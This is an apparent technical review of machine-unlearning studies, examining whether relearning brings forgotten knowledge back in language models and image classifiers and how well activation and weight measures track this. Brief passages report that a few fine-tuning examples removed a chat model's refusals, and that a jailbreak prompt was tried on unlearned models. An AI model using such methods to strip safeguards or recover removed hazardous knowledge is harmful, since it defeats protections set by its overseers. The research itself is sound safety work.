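Three of the measures use principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction in which they vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation among those at right angles to the first.

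- PCA similarity is the cosine between a layer's first principal component in the original model and in the later one.
- PCA shift is how far the layer's average activation has moved along the original model's first two components. If the movements are Δ₁ and Δ₂, its length is √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²).
- Mean PCA distance is the average of this length over all the layers. It is zero for the original model.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities between inputs.
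- Diagonal Fisher information estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

To calculate CKA, one subtracts the average activation and then lists the dot products between all pairs of inputs in a matrix. With K for the original model's matrix and M for the later model's,

CKA = Tr(KM) / √(Tr(K²) Tr(M²))

where Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The result runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the similarity patterns match up to an overall scale.

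The Fisher value of a weight w is the average over examples of (∂ log p / ∂w)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of one). If the derivative is 2 on one example and −1 on another, the Fisher value is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

A layer with two units shows how differently the first measures behave. Suppose its activations on four inputs are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The average is (0, 0), and the first component lies along the first unit. Four possible changes give these results:

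| Change to the activations | PCA similarity | PCA distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four move by (3, 4) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| All four make a quarter turn around (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All values double | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The first and third inputs swap activations | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

No single measure detects all four changes, and none of the measures detects the doubling. A PCA distance of zero therefore means only that the average has not moved along two directions. However, the distance does measure how far the relearned model remains from the original, which the parallel fraction in the logic networks could not.

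### Gradient ascent in Yi-6B

The clearest results come from gradient ascent with 100 requests, followed by relearning on all the forgotten data. The distances are averages over four runs with different random seeds and orders of requests:

| Learning rate | Model | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Retain-set accuracy (%) | Mean PCA distance on the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Original | 78.9 | 65.5 | 0 |
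| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Suppressed | 16.8 | 14.4 | 9.62 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Relearned | 80.8 | 65.2 | 2.11 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Suppressed | 9.1 | 6.2 | 11.52 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Relearned | 80.0 | 65.0 | 1.37 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Suppressed | 0.05 | 0.0 | 133.20 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Relearned | 2.1 | 1.8 | 104.58 |

Relearning removed 78 per cent of the distance at the lowest learning rate, 88 per cent at the middle one, and only about 21 per cent at the highest, where accuracy barely improved. The other measures followed the same pattern. CKA recovered after mild unlearning, but after aggressive unlearning it fell close to zero in most layers and stayed there after relearning. The Fisher values also fell by several orders of magnitude in the middle and deep layers, and relearning did not restore them.

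The distances are imprecise because there were only four runs. At the highest learning rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 60 to 206 for the suppressed models and 41 to 168 for the relearned ones, so even the small improvement is uncertain. The intervals also overlap at the two lower rates. Comparing each relearned model with the suppressed model it came from would be more precise, but the paper gives only separate averages.

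The remaining distance of 1.37 is also hard to interpret, because Xu and colleagues did not report a control in which the original model trains on the same data.

A single unlearning request did much less damage. Gradient ascent lowered forget-set accuracy to 58–65 per cent, depending on the learning rate. PCA similarity and CKA stayed near 1 in almost every layer, so relearning had little to reverse.

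### What came back with the forgotten text

Repeated gradient ascent damaged far more than Yi-6B's knowledge of the forget set. At the middle learning rate, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 39.6 per cent to zero. Its score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 73.1 to 19.6 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. After relearning on the abstracts and code, its score rose to 39.9 per cent on GSM8K and 70.2 per cent on CommonsenseQA.

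This is the paper's best evidence that relearning returns a model to its earlier state. A few batches of abstracts and code are very unlikely to teach a model school mathematics from scratch. In a linear model, brief retraining restores more than it directly teaches when it moves the weights back towards their earlier values, and something similar probably happened here. Xu and colleagues could have tested this by measuring distances between weights, but they did not.

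They also varied the relearning data for a model that gradient ascent had suppressed at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶. The suppressed model had zero accuracy on the forget set and a distance of 31.7. Each cell below gives its accuracy and distance after relearning, and the first column gives the amount of data relative to the whole forget set:

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
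|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% / 8.5 | 0.1% / 30.6 | 0.0% / 31.0 |
| 30% | 75.8% / 6.4 | 11.2% / 25.5 | 6.5% / 27.7 |
| 60% | 77.1% / 4.3 | 45.2% / 14.7 | 38.8% / 17.5 |
| 100% | 79.2% / 2.2 | 75.9% / 7.5 | 65.7% / 9.1 |

Training on the forget set restored accuracy fastest, but models with similar accuracy ended up at similar distances whatever data they were trained on. For example, training on 30 per cent of the forget set and training on the full amount of retained data both gave an accuracy of about 76 per cent, at distances of 6.4 and 7.5. If relearning on the forget set had produced a new solution, we might expect its distances to differ more from those of models retrained without the forgotten text.

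However, relearning may have mostly restored general language ability. The original model predicted even the retained text with 65.5 per cent accuracy, so much of its accuracy on the forget set could come from ordinary skill at predicting text. The activations on retained text moved away and back much as those on the forget set did, with a distance of 8.79 before relearning and 1.05 after it at the middle learning rate. Retraining a model from scratch without the forget set would show how much accuracy depends on having seen those texts, but Xu and colleagues considered this too expensive.

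Methods that left the weights almost unchanged did not reverse the unlearning. Xu and colleagues tried paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak prompt, five examples from the forget set and compressing the weights to four bits each. Accuracy stayed at 0.03 per cent or lower, and the distance stayed near 30.

### Accuracy above the original

Several relearned models predicted the forget set better than the original did, the best scoring 83.8 per cent against the original's 78.9. These models therefore differ from the original, even when their measured activations have almost returned to its values.

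Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning sharpens the features tied to the forgotten data. A simpler explanation, which their own results support, is that the relearned model had trained on those texts once more. One Yi-6B model was unlearned using gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, at the lowest learning rate. It forgot almost nothing, with an accuracy of 78.8 per cent, yet relearning still raised this to 81.8 per cent. It then exceeded the original model by a wider margin than did the relearned models that gradient ascent alone had badly damaged.

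Relearning also left Qwen-2.5-7B with slightly different scores from the original model. After six requests at the lowest learning rate, gradient ascent reduced its scores on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems, to zero. Relearning raised GSM8K to 83.2 per cent, above the original 80.1, but MATH only to 5.1, below the original 9.0. The MATH scores may not reliably measure what the model knew, though, since unlearning with NPO more than doubled them.

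### Four kinds of forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether it damages retained abilities and whether relearning reverses it. They call severe damage to both the forget and retain sets "catastrophic". Their main examples are:

| | Retained abilities mostly survive | Retained abilities collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning restores accuracy | One request | 100 requests of gradient ascent at 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
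| Relearning does not restore accuracy | WAGLE, with limited relearning data | 100 requests of gradient ascent at 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The definitions depend only on behaviour and have no precise thresholds. "Irreversible" means that a particular amount of relearning failed, so other training might still succeed.

Relearning itself may have contributed to the damage in the worst-damaged Yi-6B models. The tables list each relearned model under the learning rate used to unlearn it, which suggests that Xu and colleagues used the same rate for both. After only six unlearning requests with NPO at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, Yi-6B still scored 24.7 per cent on GSM8K, but relearning lowered this to 2.0 per cent. Relearning the suppressed models at a lower rate would show whether they could recover.

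One test score did recover in the model that gradient ascent had ruined. The test uses the probabilities the model gives to the least likely tokens to distinguish the forget set from retained text, and chance is 50 per cent. The score fell from 70.8 per cent to 26.1 after unlearning and rose to 74.5 after relearning, even though the relearned model predicted only 2.1 per cent of the forget set correctly. The test compares two sets of probabilities, so its score can recover without the knowledge returning.

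#### The WAGLE case

The ideal for unlearning is to remove the target knowledge permanently and spare everything else. Xu and colleagues came closest with WAGLE, a technique that selects influential weights and changes only those. They combined it with gradient ascent and training on the retain set:

| Relearning data | Model | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Retain-set accuracy (%) | PCA distance, forget set | PCA distance, retain set |
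|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the retain set | Suppressed | 37.8 | 55.9 | 11.84 | 6.28 |
| Half of the retain set | Relearned | 46.9 | 58.3 | 9.00 | 5.91 |
| Unrelated text | Suppressed | 27.8 | 51.4 | 26.02 | 8.37 |
| Unrelated text | Relearned | 31.5 | 53.5 | 24.56 | 8.12 |

Neither accuracy nor activations recovered much. Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3-8B gave similar results when relearned on unrelated text. But Xu and colleagues did not relearn these models on the forget set, which had worked fastest elsewhere, and they call the forgetting only "seemingly" irreversible. Unlearning had also lowered retained accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points, so it was not especially well targeted.

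The comparison with plain gradient ascent suggests that WAGLE made recovery harder. Training on a full-sized set of unrelated text raised the gradient-ascent model's accuracy from zero to 65.7 per cent, but the WAGLE model's by less than 4 points. The unlearning settings also differed, so WAGLE may not be the only reason for the gap.

### Whether small changes explain reversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues explain the difference between reversible and irreversible forgetting with a perturbation argument. Unlearning adds a change Eᵢ to the weights Wᵢ of each layer. The resulting change in the output is the sum of the effects of changing each layer alone, the extra effects of changing two layers together, and so on. If the weight changes are small or affect only a few layers, the single-layer effects dominate, and the internal features stay mostly intact. If the weight changes are large and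 widespread, the interactions between layers accumulate.

For example, a network that computes w₂w₁x, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, outputs 6 when x = 1. If unlearning lowers both weights by 0.1, the output falls to 5.51. The separate effects of the two changes total −0.5, and their interaction adds only 0.01. If unlearning instead lowers w₁ by 1.5 and w₂ by 2, the output falls to 0.5. The separate effects then total −8.5, and the interaction adds 3.

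The argument also explains why accuracy can collapse while most of the network is intact. If the correct token's score is 0.1 higher than the next one, a change of 0.2 in the last layer is enough to make the model output the wrong token.

But the argument doesn't explain why relearning should fail. Large interactions change the output a lot, though further training could still reverse them. In a linear model, relearning the whole forget set undoes gradient ascent almost completely, however far the weights have moved. Relearning may fail because badly damaged networks provide little useful gradient, which would fit the collapse in Fisher values, or because it is too brief to move the weights back a large distance.

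The evidence for the argument is mixed. For gradient ascent in Yi-6B, models with larger distances before relearning recovered less well. Distance from the original weights also helps predict recovery in image classifiers. In these runs, however, the learning rate largely determined the distance, so the learning rate would have predicted recovery just as well.

Comparisons between methods fit the prediction less well. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent produced a distance of 2.56 and reduced accuracy to zero, but relearning restored it to 77.2 per cent. NPO at a higher learning rate produced a smaller distance, 1.26, yet relearning raised accuracy only from 20.6 to 43.6 per cent. WAGLE also counts against the argument, because it changed only selected weights but its effects were among the hardest to reverse. Xu and colleagues limit the prediction to a fixed relearning procedure.

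### Whether behaviour and activations come apart

In the main Yi-6B results, behaviour and activations either both recovered or both failed to recover. Within the limits of these measures, this suggests that the models that recovered returned to their original representations rather than finding a different solution. It doesn't show that a model must return to them to regain its full behaviour.

Qwen3-14B reached almost the same accuracy after relearning from two strengths of gradient ascent, 77.2 and 77.0 per cent, but the relearned models were at distances of 1.83 and 10.58 from the original. The second had been 40.36 away before relearning, so it had come about three quarters of the way back. This looks more like an incomplete return than a different solution.

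In Yi-6B unlearned with RMU, accuracy recovered much more than activations did. At the highest learning rate, relearning raised retain-set accuracy from 5.1 to 56.8 per cent, recovering 86 per cent of the loss. On the same data, the activations' distance from those of the original model fell only from 24.60 to 17.90, or by 27 per cent. On the forget set, the model regained 56 per cent of its lost accuracy, while the distance fell by 17 per cent. RMU is designed to move activations, and the later layers may have learned to work with activations that remained displaced. Neither accuracy recovered fully, so this is a partial case of similar behaviour with different internals. A longer period of relearning would be worth testing.

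### Blind spots in the PCA measures

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the PCA measures in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, a study in which the main component returned but the behaviour did not. They trained a language model on facts about 100,000 invented people and then on questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 to about 10 per cent.

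To test whether the knowledge survived, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent when retraining started from any checkpoint in the first 150 steps, and to 96 per cent when it started from the end of the new task. Because the retraining data did not contain the tested answers, this is better evidence that the knowledge survived than a test on the retraining data would be. In a separate experiment, ten training examples made Llama-2-7B-Chat stop refusing harmful requests, and ten examples of refusals brought its safety score back from 0 to about 99 per cent.

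Zheng and colleagues then tracked the first principal component during training. It shifted noticeably early in the new task and again later, but the two shifts nearly cancelled. Accuracy on the old questions was still 20 per cent or lower, so a small net shift does not show that the behaviour has returned. The researchers interpret it as a sign that the old features are probably recoverable, and their retraining test supports this.

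Another weakness of mean PCA distance is that it tracks only the average activation. Palit and colleagues, whose model temporarily lost old facts while learning new ones, divided the movement of each fact's activations into a shift common to all the facts and a remainder specific to that fact. While the common shift partly reversed, the fact-specific changes mostly kept growing and eventually exceeded it. In such a model, the average activation would appear to be returning to its original position while the activations for individual facts moved further from theirs.

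The two kinds of change also had different effects. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part from the model's outputs, the sudden collapse in recall disappeared and only a slow decline remained. In the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B, removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. So a shift along a few directions can hide a lot of knowledge, and reversing it can restore the behaviour while smaller changes remain.

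A few very large activations can also distort the PCA measures. Language models often have a handful of hidden units whose values are hundreds of times larger than the rest. If one unit varies by hundreds and the others by about one, the first principal component points almost entirely along that unit, and the distance mostly reflects changes in that unit. In Qwen-2.5-7B, gradient ascent moved the average activation by thousands along the first component, a shift that one such hidden unit could produce.

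The distances are hard to compare between models. Qwen3-14B still had an accuracy of 75.2 per cent at a distance of 25.88, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct had fallen to 0.1 per cent at a distance of 1.79. Dividing each distance by the normal spread of the model's activations would help.

### What CKA and Fisher values leave out

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks that may share no history, which is harder than comparing a model with its own descendants. According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), CKA reliably matches corresponding layers in networks with different random starting weights, where several other measures fail. To do this, it ignores the order of the neurons, rotations of the activations and uniform changes of scale, as *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*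 (2024) explains.

Comparing a relearned model with the original doesn't require this tolerance, because their neurons are in the same order. CKA would not detect the quarter turn in the earlier example, even though the next layer would receive completely different inputs and the model would behave differently unless that layer had changed to match. Comparing activations unit by unit on the same text would be a stricter test of whether the model had returned to its original representations.

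High CKA is also weak evidence of a shared history. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* reports that CKA between separately trained networks approaches 1 as the networks get wider. A high value for a relearned model could therefore reflect the task and the network's size more than a return to its original representations.

A model can lose an important feature with little change in CKA. Suppose a layer's activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the second direction encodes the forgotten fact. Erasing the second direction leaves CKA at 0.99995. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that linear CKA, the version Xu and colleagues use, captures global structure and is less sensitive to the details of particular inputs than versions that focus on close neighbours. *No Free Efficiency*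 (2026) adds that high CKA between two layers shows that their geometry is similar, but not that one layer copies the other.

Low CKA is easier to interpret. The values near zero at the highest learning rate indicate that the main pattern of similarities was lost, so those models had clearly not returned to their original representations.

Xu and colleagues plot how many weights in a layer have Fisher values of each size. Two models could have identical plots even if different weights mattered in each, so a plot that returns to its original shape after relearning doesn't show that the same weights have become important again. Fisher values also depend on how well the model predicts the text, because the derivatives used to compute them shrink as the probability of the correct token approaches 1.

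### Directions that relearning leaves changed

Xiao and colleagues looked beyond the first two components and found that behaviour can return almost completely before all the activations do. They used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.1-8B unlearn facts about cybersecurity, then retrained it on 80 per cent of them. Accuracy on questions about the other 20 per cent fell from 57.6 to 25.1 per cent after unlearning and recovered to 57.0 per cent after retraining, but much of the change in activations along the low-variance directions remained.

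This is still closer to an incomplete return than to a new solution. Gradient ascent had barely changed the low-variance directions, so the part that relearning failed to reverse was small. The recovery ratio can exaggerate such small differences. If unlearning changes a value by 0.01 and relearning leaves it 0.008 from the original, the ratio is only 20 per cent, although the model has hardly changed.

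Low-variance directions can still matter a great deal if unlearning targets them. Xiao and colleagues' own method excludes chosen directions from the unlearning objective, so forgetting has to happen in the others. When they excluded the average activation and the 31 directions with the highest variance, accuracy after relearning was 31.6 per cent. It was 36.9 per cent when they excluded 32 directions of intermediate variance, and 37.6 per cent when they excluded 32 random directions. The gain in robustness therefore came from excluding the dominant directions specifically.

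The average activation may be especially easy to restore. In the biology test, accuracy after relearning was 26.4 per cent when the average was excluded as a separate direction and 35.4 per cent when it was not. In the cybersecurity test, excluding it made almost no difference. If the biology result is typical, mean PCA distance tracks a part of the activations that is particularly likely to return.

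Xiao and colleagues also tried to force a return. Instead of training the suppressed model on the forgotten text in the usual way, they trained it to reproduce the original model's activations on 80 per cent of the forget set. Accuracy on the remaining 20 per cent changed as follows in the cybersecurity test:

| Unlearning method | Before matching activations (%) | After matching activations (%) |
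|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.2 | 58.6 |
| Strongest existing method | 19.1 | 35.8 |
| The same method, avoiding dominant directions | 25.8 | 28.7 |

For gradient ascent, pulling the activations back on some texts restored the answers to questions about others. This is more direct evidence than a correlation between accuracy and distance, because the training targeted only the activations and the answers still returned. The same training failed almost completely for the method that avoided the dominant directions. Xiao and colleagues argue that the low-variance directions encode details specific to each example, so matching some examples does little to restore the rest. But they do not report how closely the activations matched after this training, so it may have failed to restore them even on the texts it used.

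## Image classifiers: distance from the original weights and the return of forgotten examples

Xu and colleagues could not compare their language models with ones retrained from scratch, because retraining would have taken too much computation, but image classifiers are small enough for this comparison. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers unlearn individual pictures, trained them again and compared them with a model that had never seen those pictures. Classifiers whose weights had stayed close to the original after unlearning recognized nearly all the forgotten pictures again, even though the new training data did not include them. Those that had moved further away recovered less. This suggests that the first group moved back towards their original weights, but Siddiqui and colleagues did not measure where any relearned model's weights ended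 up.

### Recovering pictures without seeing them again

The main model was ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11 million weights. Siddiqui and colleagues trained it to sort the 50,000 small training images in the standard CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They then used various methods to make it unlearn 500 airplane pictures, a tenth of that class. For relearning, they trained it for ten epochs on the retain set, either alone or with 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures. They measured accuracy only on the forgotten pictures left out of relearning.

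The 500 chosen pictures were atypical, the kind a classifier often gets wrong unless it has trained on them. An airplane photographed from an odd angle might be one. A model retrained from scratch without them got fewer than half of them right.

Several methods lowered the original model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about the same level, around 50 per cent. SCRUB trains a model to keep its original predictions on the retain set and depart from them on the forget set. Random Relabeling gives each forgotten picture a new random label at every training step. Circuit Breakers pushes the activations for forgotten pictures away from their original values. After any of these, training on the retain set alone raised accuracy on the forgotten pictures to nearly 100 per cent. The same training barely changed the accuracy of the model retrained from scratch.

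This control strengthens the result because it would also have learned the missing labels if the retain set had contained enough information to work them out. The researchers knew exactly which pictures to leave out, whereas it is hard to list every document that taught a language model a fact, and the model may reconstruct a forgotten fact from related ones.

Typical pictures could not have shown this, because a classifier recognizes an ordinary picture of an airplane whether or not it has trained on it. The control scores nearly 100 per cent on such pictures both before and after relearning, so a recovered memory would look the same as ordinary generalization. Randomly chosen pictures have the same problem, because most are typical.

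When the relearning data included 100 of the forgotten airplanes, the control improved slightly on the other forgotten airplanes, perhaps because it had become more likely to answer "airplane" in general. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes. The control no longer improved, but many of the unlearned models still reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy.

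A model unlearned with SCRUB also recovered less when the researchers retrained it on CIFAR-10's test images, which it had never trained on, instead of the retain set. Based on the linear model, a possible reason is that the original weights fit the retain set almost perfectly, so training on that set can lead back to them. The original weights misclassify some of the test images, so training on those pulls the weights partly elsewhere. The test set's smaller size, about a fifth of the retain set's, may also have contributed.

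A common privacy test gave little indication of this for most methods. The test uses a model's error on a picture to predict whether the model trained on it, and guessing would be right half the time. The test was right 51.6 per cent of the time for SCRUB and 55.0 per cent for Circuit Breakers, compared with 52.2 per cent for the control. The exception was Random Relabeling, at 94.8 per cent.

The main pattern also appeared on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and with ResNet-34, which has about 21 million weights. It was weaker on Imagenette, a set of larger pictures. On Imagenette, SCRUB lowered accuracy only to 85.7 per cent, and relearning on the retain set raised it to 93.4, while the control's accuracy fell from 67.5 to 63.5. Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

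### Weight distance and linear mode connectivity

To explain why some methods resisted relearning better than others, Siddiqui and colleagues compared the weights of the original and suppressed models in two ways. The first was the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. If only two weights change, by 3 and 4, the distance is 5.

The second was linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models on the straight line between the two:

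θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_s

At α = 0 this is the original model, at α = 1 the suppressed one, and at α = 0.5 each weight is the average of its two values. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, define the barrier between two models as the largest rise in loss above what one would expect from the two ends:

barrier = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ₀) − αL(θ_s)]

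L is the loss, a measure of error. Two models are linearly connected if the barrier is close to zero. Siddiqui and colleagues plotted accuracy along the line, where a barrier shows up as a dip.

SCRUB, Random Relabeling and Circuit Breakers moved the weights only a short distance, and there was no barrier between the SCRUB model and the original. Two methods that were more resistant to relearning moved the weights further and produced a barrier. One of them, which the paper calls Catastrophic Forgetting, trains on the retain set while weight decay shrinks the weights. The other, L1 Sparse, uses an L1 penalty on the weights. A barrier also separated the retrained-from-scratch model from the original, although both had started from the same random weights.

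Siddiqui and colleagues then tested the idea with three more methods. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original. Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT), taken from earlier research on making models recognize things in different ways, creates a barrier between the two models by penalizing good performance at their midpoint.

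The first two methods produced the longest distances and the strongest resistance. CBFT produced a larger barrier than other methods but a fairly short distance, and it resisted relearning less well than the first two. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider distance a better predictor of resistance than the barrier. That judgement rests largely on CBFT, though, which resisted relearning well on CIFAR-100. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance in ResNet-34, possibly because the researchers had reused the smaller model's settings.

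Exact figures for two of the methods show how far recovery went when the relearning data were the retain set alone:

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget-set accuracy before relearning (%) | Forget-set accuracy after relearning (%) | Test accuracy after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 30 | 77.8 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
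| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 89.6 |

Even with Weight Distortion, accuracy on the forgotten pictures ended about ten points above the control's, so some influence of those pictures probably survived. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, and the table shows a gap of about three points between the two methods after 100 epochs.

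### Why a longer displacement could reduce recovery

A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so it can recover an answer without recovering the original scores. Whether it does can depend on how far unlearning moved the weights, as well as on how much of that change is later undone. Suppose that the right class for a forgotten picture originally led by 1 point, and that unlearning lowered this lead by 3, to −2. If training on the retain set undoes 80 per cent of the change, the lead rises to 0.4 and the answer is right again. If unlearning had moved the weights of a linear model three times as far in the same direction, the lead would have fallen by 9, to −8. Undoing 80 per cent of that change would raise it only to −0.8, and the answer would still be wrong.

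The direction in which the weights move may matter as much as the distance. The noise in Weight Distortion has a standard deviation of 0.02, so most weights change by less than 0.02, but over 11 million weights the total distance is about 66. Because the noise is random, little of it lies in directions that the retain set can correct. Stone and Jupp's formula for random damage gives a rough estimate. About 49,500 pictures with ten class scores each place at most 495,000 constraints on 11 million weights, so relearning in a linear model would undo no more than about 4.5 per cent of the squared distance. SCRUB moves the weights by following gradients computed from pictures, and further training on pictures is more likely to reverse such a change.

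Distance and direction therefore varied together in this comparison. To separate their effects, researchers could move a SCRUB model's weights farther from the original weights in the same direction, then repeat the relearning on the same data.

The missing barrier may also help explain SCRUB's weakness. If accuracy on the retain set stays high all the way back to the original weights, training on that set does not prevent a return to them. But this doesn't explain why training would move the model toward those weights.

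### Where the relearned models ended up

The paper and its appendices report distances only from the original model to the suppressed one. They do not give the distance from the original model to the relearned one, or the length or direction of the recovery vector. That the weights return is therefore an inference from the return of the behaviour and the short distance between the original and suppressed models.

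Training on other pictures restored the labels of particular unusual ones. Random movement of the weights would be unlikely to do this, so the most plausible explanation is that relearning undid at least part of their displacement. But the example with class scores shows that a model can reach 100 per cent accuracy after only a partial return.

A short distance between the relearned and original models would not show that relearning had moved the model back toward its original weights, either. The SCRUB model started near the original and trained briefly at a low learning rate, so it would probably have stayed nearby whichever way it moved. Researchers would need to measure what fraction of the displacement caused by unlearning was reversed by relearning, and compute the same figures for an original model trained on the retain set for the same ten epochs. Siddiqui and colleagues have published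 their code, so others could save the three checkpoints and compare them.

If unlearning moves the weights only slightly, rounding them can reverse the change without any training. For example, 0.512 and 0.498 both become 0.5 when rounded to one decimal place. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that this is why storing weights with fewer bits has restored unlearned knowledge in some large language models. In their classifiers, rounding had little effect on accuracy for the forgotten pictures until it was coarse enough to ruin the whole model, so relearning must have done something that rounding did not.

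### Identical behaviour with distant weights

Distances and barriers can both be large between networks that compute the same function. One reason is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can add them to output the absolute value of x. Swapping the two neurons leaves the output the same for every input, but changes the incoming weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), a distance of about 2.8. The midpoint between the two networks has incoming weights of (0, 0) and always outputs zero, so there is a barrier between them.

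Rescaling has a similar effect. The earlier two-weight network computes 6x with weights (2, 3) or (6, 1), which are 4.5 apart, but their midpoint, (4, 2), computes 8x. ResNets also contain normalization layers, which largely cancel any uniform change in the size of the preceding weights, so halving those weights would move the model a long way while barely changing what it computes.

Ito and colleagues reordered the neurons of separately trained networks to match them as closely as possible. This left only small loss barriers between the networks but hardly brought their weights closer. For two ResNet20 networks, the distance fell by 7 per cent, from 711 to 661, yet averaging their weights after reordering gave a network that classified 88.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The reordering worked because it aligned the directions that each layer amplifies most, which matter most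 for the output. Two networks can therefore be linearly connected even when their weights are far apart.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case, in which models behave alike but are not linearly connected. Konda trained 50 small transformers from different random starting weights to sort elliptic curves, a kind of equation from number theory, into two groups. All of them were about 99 per cent accurate, and any two gave the same answer for more than 98.8 per cent of the test curves. Yet none of the 1,225 pairs was linearly connected. Along the straight line between two models' weights, accuracy fell on average to a low of 44 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Konda did not reorder or rescale the neurons before comparing the models, and attributes the drop in accuracy to the fact that neurons can be reordered or rescaled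 without changing a model's output. The models were also similar internally, with 198 of their 200 first-layer attention heads attending more to prime-numbered positions in the input than to the others.

A barrier between a relearned model and its original would therefore not prove that the model had found a new way to do the task. This caution matters more for the classifier retrained from scratch, whose distance and barrier may partly reflect a different order of neurons, than for relearned models, which keep the original order. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* found that most unlearned models were not linearly connected with retrained ones on measures of forgetting. It concludes that unlearning and retraining work by different mechanisms, but a barrier alone is weak evidence for that.

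The same paper shows that connected models can behave differently. Along a path between two language models that had both unlearned news articles with RMU, measures of forgetting and retained knowledge stayed nearly constant, but a privacy leakage score, which is best near zero, varied between −100 and +100. The barriers also depended on how the models were trained. The largest barrier was 3.0 on the paper's scale when two unlearned models differed only in their random seeds, and 8.8 when only one model in the pair had trained on its data in a planned order.

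### Distance as a predictor in language models

Two later papers question whether total distance predicts resistance in language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a large change may damage the model without making it robust if it falls mostly on weights that the retained abilities need, while a small change may be robust if it falls on the weights that matter most for the forgotten material. The paper proposes measuring how well an unlearning update concentrates on the weights important to the forgotten material and spares those the retained abilities need.

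*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) provides evidence of the first problem. It applied the same relearning procedure to 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Some regained little accuracy because their general behaviour had collapsed, which could easily be mistaken for successful unlearning. Versions unlearned with RMU, whose changes were more specific to the forgotten material, regained about 27 percentage points. Across all 11, larger internal changes on the forgotten material correlated with more recovery (rank correlation 0.65). Some versions had barely changed and so had little to regain, which may help explain why this seems to contradict the result for classifiers.

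The classifiers may have the same problem in a milder form. The most resistant ones also had the lowest test accuracy, so general damage could explain part of their resistance. But they still classified about 90 per cent of test images correctly, which is far from collapse.

### Weight paths over repeated forgetting and relearning

If relearning returned a model to its original weights, repeated forgetting and relearning should move the weights in a closed loop. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, recorded such a path and found that it circled without returning to its starting point. They trained language models on a fixed sequence of news articles, with ten steps per article, and repeated the sequence several times. The model partly forgot each article while it trained on the others.

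When Yang and colleagues trained a model on articles in a fixed, repeating order, it forgot each article but began to recover it before reaching it again. In a model with a billion weights and a cycle of 100 articles, the error on the first article peaked around the 60th article of the second round. By the end of that round, the model had recovered from more than half of the forgetting. Siddiqui and colleagues see a resemblance to their own result, in which training on other data also brought back forgotten pictures. But the effect disappeared when Yang and colleagues shuffled the articles in every round, and Siddiqui and colleagues describe no fixed order of pictures, so the two results may have different causes.

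The cosines between the full weight vectors at different times were all very close to 1, which would make any relearned model look like a nearly perfect return. Yang and colleagues therefore subtracted the average weights over one cycle from the weights at each point:

w_res(t) = w(t) − average of w over the cycle centred on t

These residuals were most similar at points one full cycle apart, when the model had just trained on the same article or one near it in the sequence. The last layer's weights, plotted along the three directions in which they varied most, followed a helix that made one turn per cycle and gradually converged. Just before an article came up again, the weights moved closer to where they had been after the model last trained on it.

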